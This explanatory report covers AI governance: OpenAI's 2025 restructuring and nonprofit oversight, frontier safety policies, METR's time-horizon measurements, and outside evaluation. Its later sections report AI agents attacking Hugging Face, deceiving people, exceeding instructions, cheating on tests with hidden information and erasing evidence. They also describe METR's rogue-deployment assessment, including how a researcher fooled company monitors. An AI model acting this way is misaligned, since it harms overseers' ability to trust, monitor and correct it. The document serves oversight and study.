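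It is less clear what the episode shows about safety. The board said publicly that it had lost confidence in its chief executive, not that it was stopping a dangerous model. So the episode tested whether a nonprofit board could remove a chief executive whom investors and staff wanted to keep. Staff would have had much less reason to walk out over a narrower decision, such as delaying one release by a month.

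After Altman's return, Microsoft took a nonvoting seat on the board, which it later gave up. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, left and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and promised to do more. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, wrote in The Economist that companies' self-regulation would not withstand large profit incentives, and that governments had to step in.

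### What the 2025 restructuring changed

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The main goal, according to The Fletcher School, was to attract more investment. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed having a public benefit corporation run the business while a separate nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no control.

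OpenAI could not easily do this if the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. A charity has no shareholders to sue its board, but in Delaware the attorney general represents the people the charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review in October 2024, and Rob Bonta of California was also investigating.

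Nonprofits and former employees pressed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. One coalition, Not For Private Gain, brought together a former OpenAI employee, Page Hedley, and staff of two nonprofits, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Another, Eyes on OpenAI, formed after the company explored ending nonprofit control. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was complying with the law and that many of the arguments in one petition "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

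That same month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Not For Private Gain (2025) called this possibly a step in the right direction but asked for details. The details came in October 2025, when OpenAI completed the restructuring and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and with the plan of December 2024:

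| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing | Safety approvals and the choice of directors |
| Can the attorneys general oversee it? | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, through the nonprofit and 20 conditions |
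| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Must OpenAI help a safer rival that gets close to AGI first? | Yes, under its charter | Not by default | Yes, under its charter |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The coalition therefore recovered much of what the first plan would have removed, but the nonprofit still ended up with less than it had before. Its two largest losses were the governance of AGI and the right to profits above the caps. The promise to help a safer rival is also weaker than it appears in the table, because OpenAI did not write it into the company's certificate of incorporation.

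### Who controls the company now

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. Microsoft got 27%, slightly more than the Foundation, and employees and other investors got the rest. The Foundation also holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, however small its financial stake. The Fletcher School and Fortune (2026) both say the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, but they confuse a share of the profits with a share of the votes.

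The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can two-thirds of the shareholders, as long as they remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could gradually push out directors who put the mission ahead of returns, but this would be difficult because the Foundation's own shares count in the vote and it would choose the replacements.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) details the conditions, and Delaware's are similar. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company needs approval for its actions in this area from the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, which can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend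 its board meetings and receives its safety information.

OpenAI needs the nonprofit's written consent to change the company's mission or sell its main assets. The nonprofit must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weakening its own rights, and he can hire experts at its expense to review the deal. The company has to publish a yearly report on its mission, and its executives must be available to meet his office every quarter. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

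These terms are much stronger than the safety policies that developers write for themselves. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by issuing a new version of its policy, but OpenAI cannot drop Bonta's conditions without his consent. The conditions' main weakness is that the public doesn't know exactly what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Part of the answer is in a board document from September 2024 that OpenAI had not released two years later.

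Immediately after the restructuring, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company, so the same people had to represent both the public and shareholders. Bonta's remedy was annual training on the directors' duties, plus a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

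Fortune also points out that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing, but the agreement with California defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the tax form. Fortune describes that filing as the last in which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity.

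### The subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI also sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to nonprofits that had criticised it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy links them to the litigation over the restructuring. One went to Encode AI. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home at dinner time. He said OpenAI was demanding his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of using its court case with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode.

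Kwon's explanation accounts for only part of the demand. A company can reasonably ask whether the man suing it is paying for a campaign against it, but Calvin's conversations with legislators are weak evidence of who funds Encode. A small charity has to spend money and staff time responding to even a justified subpoena, so a developer can make criticism more expensive without winning in court.

### Musk's lawsuit

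Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman removed and the restructuring reversed, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. His lawyer called the attorneys general's agreement "a hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

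On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury decided that any harm to him had occurred before the cutoff dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

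The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI broke its charitable promises. It also shows that a private litigant can be a poor guardian of the public interest. Musk had given money and had a real grievance, but unlike an attorney general, he had a conflict of interest because he by then owned a competing AI company, as OpenAI's lawyers kept pointing out.

The trial produced the best evidence yet that the nonprofit uses its powers. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomes this but points out that outsiders don't know which models he meant or why the committee acted. Weissman's charge that the nonprofit never imposes itself now looks too strong, though we can't tell from two delays without details how it would handle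 a very expensive delay.

### What the Foundation did in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation started making grants under its new programmes in 2026 and aimed to give away $1 billion by the end of its financial year, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*. Its largest gift by September was $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, which helps people get treatment for hepatitis C. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, after the Foundation launched an Alzheimer's programme in April. In October, the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 American nonprofits that would share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism.

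These sums are large for almost any charity but small compared with the Foundation's stake, which was worth close to $200 billion by September. A US private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which would be about $10 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity and has no such minimum. It also could not easily spend that much, because most of its wealth is in shares of one company that is not yet publicly traded.

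The Foundation's "AI resilience" programme funds technical ways to reduce AI's risks. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the programme will avoid research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's own models. Owning part of the company also gives the nonprofit a reason to avoid delays. In the invented example where a month of testing costs a developer $2 billion, a 26% owner bears $520 million of the cost. The nonprofit's directors can't keep that money for themselves, but they may want it for Alzheimer's research. The nonprofit also receives extra shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the directors another reason to prefer speed.

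The attack on Hugging Face in July tested the Foundation's oversight more severely than any release had. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations three days later. These decisions all concerned safety, where the nonprofit's authority is strongest. Yet by September, Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. It also found no sign that the committee had its own staff, and the Foundation still had no chief executive.

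On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as its second director with no seat on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, notes that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now free of the conflict of interest that comes from sitting on both boards. Christiano's expertise matters, but the other nine directors can outvote the two of them.

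In November, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the attack. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. Bonta could use those laws against a developer with no nonprofit, so the suit is not yet evidence that the 2025 conditions can be enforced.

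### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to avoid OpenAI's problem by giving its outside overseers no equity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, has places for five trustees, who can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Under the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing, the trust keeps that power and the seven founders get 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public investors therefore cannot take over the board. But the trust's majority may depend on the founders. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's summary, reports that the trust elects three of seven directors directly and only nominates a fourth. A committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that director's appointment or removal.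 The trust also cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Nobody outside Anthropic has the role that Bonta and Jennings play at OpenAI, and its general counsel told Time in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to sue over the company's mission.

### Whether nonprofit control failed

The case that nonprofit control failed rests mainly on November 2023, when the board used its greatest power, firing the CEO, and had to reinstate him within a week. Two years later the nonprofit lost its say over AGI and over most of the business. OpenAI had become more like its competitors, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein had warned a nonprofit developer would have to do to keep up with them.

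The opposite argument starts from OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have ended nonprofit control entirely. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to carry it out, including a $40 billion investment from SoftBank, half of which depended on a restructuring. It still had to give the nonprofit a veto over unsafe releases and the sole right to appoint directors. The two attorneys general could insist on this only because OpenAI was a charity, and they would have no such power over a reorganisation of Google.

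Both accounts are partly right. The board could not restrain the company on its own once investors and staff had billions of dollars at stake. But the charity's legal duties gave outsiders a way to intervene, even after the board was defeated. The nonprofit structure therefore did much more to enable public enforcement than to restrain the company from within.

That makes the result depend on the enforcers, who have their own incentives. Bonta's agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California and emphasises the jobs and tax revenue this brings. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might be more reluctant. OpenAI's planned stock-market listing would also add many more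 shareholders who want returns. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's veto will remain in place after the listing.

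## Research and planning for powerful AI outside the companies

Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, most nonprofits have no say over an AI developer. They have to produce ideas that companies and governments choose to use. Frontier safety policies are the clearest success. The original proposal is public, so anyone can compare it with what the companies adopted.

### Where frontier safety policies came from

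METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. Under the proposal, a developer decides in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards and tests for them regularly. If it finds one before better safeguards are ready, it stops making its models more capable. Outsiders should be able to check that the developer keeps these commitments. ARC Evals credited much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later.

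Suppose tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer may not deploy the model, even to its own staff, unless it can reliably stop users from getting that help. It also may not develop further models with the same ability until it can protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

ARC Evals wanted the idea to appeal both to people who expect a catastrophe from AI and to people who don't. Development would pause if tests found danger and could continue while they found none. This depends on reliable tests, and ARC Evals admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch danger early without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary policies to be insufficient. A month after publication, it edited the post to stress this because readers worried that people would treat the policies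 as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic published the first company frontier AI safety policy in September 2023 and wrote that ARC Evals' framework "inspired our approach". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the only three detailed policies then available, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The latest edition (2025) covers twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still not published a policy, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China.

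Governments then took up parts of the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice commits its signatories to define measurable levels of risk and to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a free template that any developer can copy, draws on that code. It appeared less than two years after the idea began at METR.

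### What adoption left out

For its latest comparison, METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
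| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Promises that could stop a release or a training run are rarer than promises to add safeguards. The bottom row may matter most. A model often does better after extra training or with better tools, so a weak test can place it below a threshold it has actually crossed. If so, even a policy with strict limits may never require anyone to stop.

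The counts are also generous, because METR includes some very soft wording. It counts Nvidia's policy, which refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", as having conditions for halting development. xAI will release a model if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. OpenAI's policy lets the chief executive accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, commit more firmly to pausing development if they cannot reduce a risk enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the policies have "weak teeth". The institute campaigns for tougher rules, but the excerpts METR collected largely support its conclusion.

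ARC Evals had allowed one exception to the pause: a careful developer might continue if careless rivals did, but only after trying every alternative, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. In 2026, after METR's comparison, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause, so the count of eight may now be too high.

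ARC Evals hoped voluntary policies would give governments practice for binding rules. That part of its plan has worked much better than the pause.

### Time horizons

METR's other widely used idea is to express an AI model's ability in hours. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

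METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h*, the chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and *b* = 1 completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so it can't be relied on to finish half a day's work.

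The results depend on which tasks METR includes. When it enlarged its set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. This raises the implied yearly growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to almost sevenfold.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem by reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. A task that takes people 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes them two minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the rapid growth in earlier years may reflect these easier gains, which is a reason for caution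 about extrapolating the trend.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in their title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR added longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Models kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

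### Epoch's data

In its best-known series, Epoch AI estimates training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which developers often keep secret. The estimates can be based on hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of capacity, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so these estimates give outsiders an idea of who has to comply.

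Epoch also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch assumes that each model has a single ability level and each benchmark a single difficulty level, and estimates both from the scores. This lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. But a single number hides differences between skills, such as when a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at planning.

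Epoch and METR publish these figures for free, and people well outside the safety movement rely on them. In their report, Bengio and colleagues, who include an Epoch researcher, measure progress in coding by the length of task that AI agents can reliably complete. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart a "key reference" for that report. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a Google DeepMind engineer wrote that the chart was many people's introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal.

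### Why not let the companies measure themselves?

Companies know more about their own models than METR or Epoch does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these are better evidence than METR's chart because they come from messy real work, and that they show AI to be much less capable than the chart implies.

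But each company decides which figures to release. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI. The companies also measure different tasks, so nobody can tell from their figures who is ahead. A company may want its AI to look powerful if it is about to sell shares, or tame if it faces new rules, and readers can't tell which motive shaped a given figure.

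Anthropic had estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. In autumn 2026, METR studied the company with access to confidential data and put the figure at 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Anthropic's published estimate was roughly right, and if anything too low. Some of its staff had guessed in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster, but METR dismissed those answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic could have said the same publicly, but investors and critics would have had less reason to believe it.

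Nonprofits can still take money from AI companies, as Epoch did when OpenAI paid for one of its mathematics benchmarks. A better reason to trust METR and Epoch is that they publish their methods, which allowed Fithian to find a flaw in one of those methods.

### Four plans for powerful AI

Measurements can show how close powerful AI is, but somebody still has to decide what to do when it arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who helped ARC Evals frame its safety policies, called one version of this decision the "deployment problem" in 2022, when he was running the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns a hypothetical developer that could build an AI powerful enough to transform the world within a year. If the developer deploys the AI too soon, the AI may pursue goals of its own, but waiting may let somebody less careful deploy one first.

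Karnofsky addressed his advice mainly to that developer. He said it should use its lead to test and align its AI, keep dangerous technical details secret, share what it learns about safety, and support an international body that monitors other projects. Once its AI is safe enough, the developer should use it defensively, for example to fix security holes before other people's AI can exploit them. The plan assumes that a careful developer is ahead, by six months to two years in his main example, and offers little if several companies are level. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025.

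*AI 2027* is a story about a fictional American company racing a Chinese rival to build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project. The company automates programming in early 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year, with the rival close behind. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down, switches to models whose reasoning people can follow, and keeps control, although a small committee ends up with enormous power.

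*AI 2027* is a forecast for the public and policymakers, and it does not recommend either of its endings as a plan. Its central assumption is that AI which automates AI research will speed up its own development, and that shortages of chips, data or ideas will not slow it much. It relies on METR's time horizons to date the key steps.

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In November, the blogger Zvi judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI was speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's Anthropic study. Naam concluded the opposite the same month, because OpenAI's agents handle much shorter tasks than the scenario predicts. Both can be right, because Zvi looks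 at how fast scores are rising on tasks with clear answers, while Naam looks at how much real research an agent can finish alone. The scenario's dates depend on both continuing to rise, so Naam's evidence seriously weakens them, but it does less to weaken the scenario's warning about racing.

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft international agreement, which the United States and China would lead, to stop anyone from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch estimates for GPT-4, and require supervision of those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility open to monitoring. The draft would also forbid research into training powerful AI with less computing power, because such research would soon make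 the limits ineffective.

The agreement would work only if both governments came to share MIRI's view of the danger and chips remained scarce and easy to track. The research ban looks like the weakest part, because inspectors can find data centres much more easily than they can detect research. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, has the most modest plan. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, start from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. They reviewed the literature, interviewed people in business and civil society, and observed five tabletop exercises. They then looked for steps that need no new law:

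- Developers and cloud companies could set up separate risk teams, with formal ways to raise alarms, and put their case that a system is safe in writing. A smaller business that only uses AI could start by naming a responsible executive and listing where it uses the technology.
- Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of their business.
- Employers, unions, charities and community groups could retrain workers, prepare for local shocks and give people reliable information.

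The second item matters most because it is the only one that puts pressure on a developer that doesn't want to cooperate. It works if customers and insurers care enough to refuse to do business with the developer. But it has the same limit as liability for a catastrophe that would bankrupt both the developer and its insurer.

### Objections to this work

Outside research into the dangers of powerful AI could hasten them. A public chart of rapid progress can attract investors, and a good test gives developers a target to train for. Some researchers also move into industry. In 2025 three from Epoch, including one of its founders, left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Anthropic took the risk of speeding up AI development seriously enough to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold information that "could accelerate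 other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The usual reply is that developers already measure their own models with far more staff and computing power, so they learn little from an outside chart. This is fairly convincing for measurements of time horizons but weaker for research methods that a rival could copy. Researchers can publish their conclusions and withhold the methods, but readers then have to take more on trust.

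A second objection is that small institutes lack the computing power and access to do work that matters. METR admits in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it tests some models late and skips others because of "limited capacity". Anyone restricted to public models in 2026 could also have missed the speed-up at Anthropic, which, according to Zvi, becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

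Some useful work, including all four plans, needs no access. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders could watch for AI systems slipping out of control without the companies' help. Outsiders would collect conversations that users post online, look for unexpected connections between computer systems, and compare what an AI claims to be doing with what it does. Bollinger and colleagues accept that these methods can't detect a loss of control in real time or with much confidence, and nobody has tested them on a confirmed case. Outsiders also still need the companies' cooperation to study the newest models.

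The planners may also think too much alike. Naam points out that several famous forecasts rest on the same METR data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the same people are also involved in different efforts. Karnofsky, for example, was behind both a plan and the framing of the safety policies. All four plans assume that AI could soon transform society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did. If they are right, a treaty to halt AI would prevent little harm at great economic cost.

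The plans differ in whom they trust. Karnofsky relies on a careful developer, MIRI on governments, and RAND on customers, insurers and employers. The plans are more alike in their timing, for which Zvi offers a sensible test in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027, and he rejects any plan that needs more time than that or that fails if superintelligence comes later. RAND's measures pass most easily, because retraining and safety teams are worth having either way, but they are also the least likely to stop a determined developer.

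Companies publish a lot of safety research too, and OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Nonprofits can't match that volume, so they contribute most where a company has a reason not to do the research. A developer has little to gain from a table that compares the gaps in its policy with those of eleven other companies, or from a common measure that shows it falling behind. MIRI's agreement would forbid every frontier developer's next model, and no company is likely to pay its staff to work out how inspectors could enforce it.

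## How outside evaluators test models and investigate incidents

Anyone can test a released model, but an evaluator needs the company's cooperation to study an unreleased one or to learn how the company uses and monitors its own AI. After the two sides agree on terms, the company gives the evaluator access. The evaluator runs its tests and writes a private report. The company then removes its confidential information, and the evaluator publishes the rest.

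### From agreement to publication

An outside evaluator's agreement with a developer limits the findings before the work begins, because it sets what the evaluator may examine, for which period, and what it may publish. An investigator can answer every agreed question correctly and still leave out what a regulator would ask first. When OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which was whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

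Evaluators' access varies widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on a single document, Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 risk report. Reviewers who see only a document can judge whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is true or complete.

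METR had much more information when it assessed another section of the same report, about AI that speeds up AI research. It spent 11 weeks on the review and had access to internal test scores, data about training and interviews with staff, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's "early warning threshold", while Anthropic did not believe they had. The two reviews are not directly comparable because the sections covered different dangers, but a reviewer with only the risk report would have struggled to reach METR's conclusion about the threshold.

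An evaluator with access also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to make evaluators work on company premises.

To test a model, an evaluator gives it tasks, scores the results and reads the record of how the model got them. A success shows that the model can do the task, as long as it didn't cheat. According to Business Standard, METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly used hidden information to pass difficult tests. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model may be able to do a task but fail when it has poor tools or too little time.

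A private report lets the company correct errors and fix problems before the public hears of them. Readers can't see what changed between drafts unless the evaluator tells them. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing, and that their conclusions stayed the same.

Next, the company removes confidential material. When Anthropic redacted the 11-week study, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't check the reasoning that depends on it. For example, METR's best guess was that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, but 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number.

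When evaluators publish their work, other researchers can challenge the methods, as Fithian did with METR's time horizons. But the findings may already be out of date when they appear. METR's largest evaluation came out two months after the period it covered, and the companies had kept training models in the meantime.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents that companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It also assessed how well a rogue deployment could withstand the company's security and monitoring.

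Risk assessments usually cover one model at the time of its release. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR instead assessed each company as a whole. It thinks this approach is much better suited to the risk that AI agents act against their developers, since a company can use a powerful model internally long before releasing it, or never release it at all.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its confidential information could be made public. No company had the right to approve the final report, but any of them could have quietly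 dropped out earlier.

METR organised its evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, sets out what it used:

| | Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | What could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and companies' information about internal use | They completed software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. |
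| Motive | Would they try to do harm? | Real incidents, the incentives in training, and companies' own experiments | They routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks. METR knew of no extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
| Opportunity | Would safeguards stop them? | The models' design, four benchmarks run without written reasoning, and tests of monitoring | Monitors caught many real cases, but their quality varied and people or agents could disable or fool them. |

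The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to figuring out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, one of the benchmarks, which METR built with Epoch AI, agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. They recreated some programs that would take a person weeks.

METR assessed motive mainly from what agents had done. It collected incidents from companies' publications, their private disclosures and its own tests, then rated each by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped and how hard it had tried to hide this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of incidents. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes one in which an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and then erased evidence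 of how it had reached its answer.

Motive is the weakest part of the case, because agents that cheat to finish a task don't necessarily want to escape human control. But an agent could also start a rogue deployment to finish a task, for example if it needed more computing power, so METR had good reason to take the incidents seriously.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes the most unusual evidence about opportunity, which came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil version of its model Claude. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt. At the time, none of the four companies' best models could reason at length without writing their reasoning down,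 so METR concluded that a current model would find it very hard to fool the monitors. This conclusion holds only while models need to reason in text that people can read.

METR concluded that agents in February and March "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

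"Plausibly" is METR's judgment, and METR gave no probability. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. The more reassuring half of the conclusion depends on the company noticing a problem and starting to investigate.

METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, but no second report covering several companies appears to have come out by early December. METR's November assessment covers only Anthropic, and the update by Kinniment and colleagues that month is about public models. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November, but for narrower assessments.

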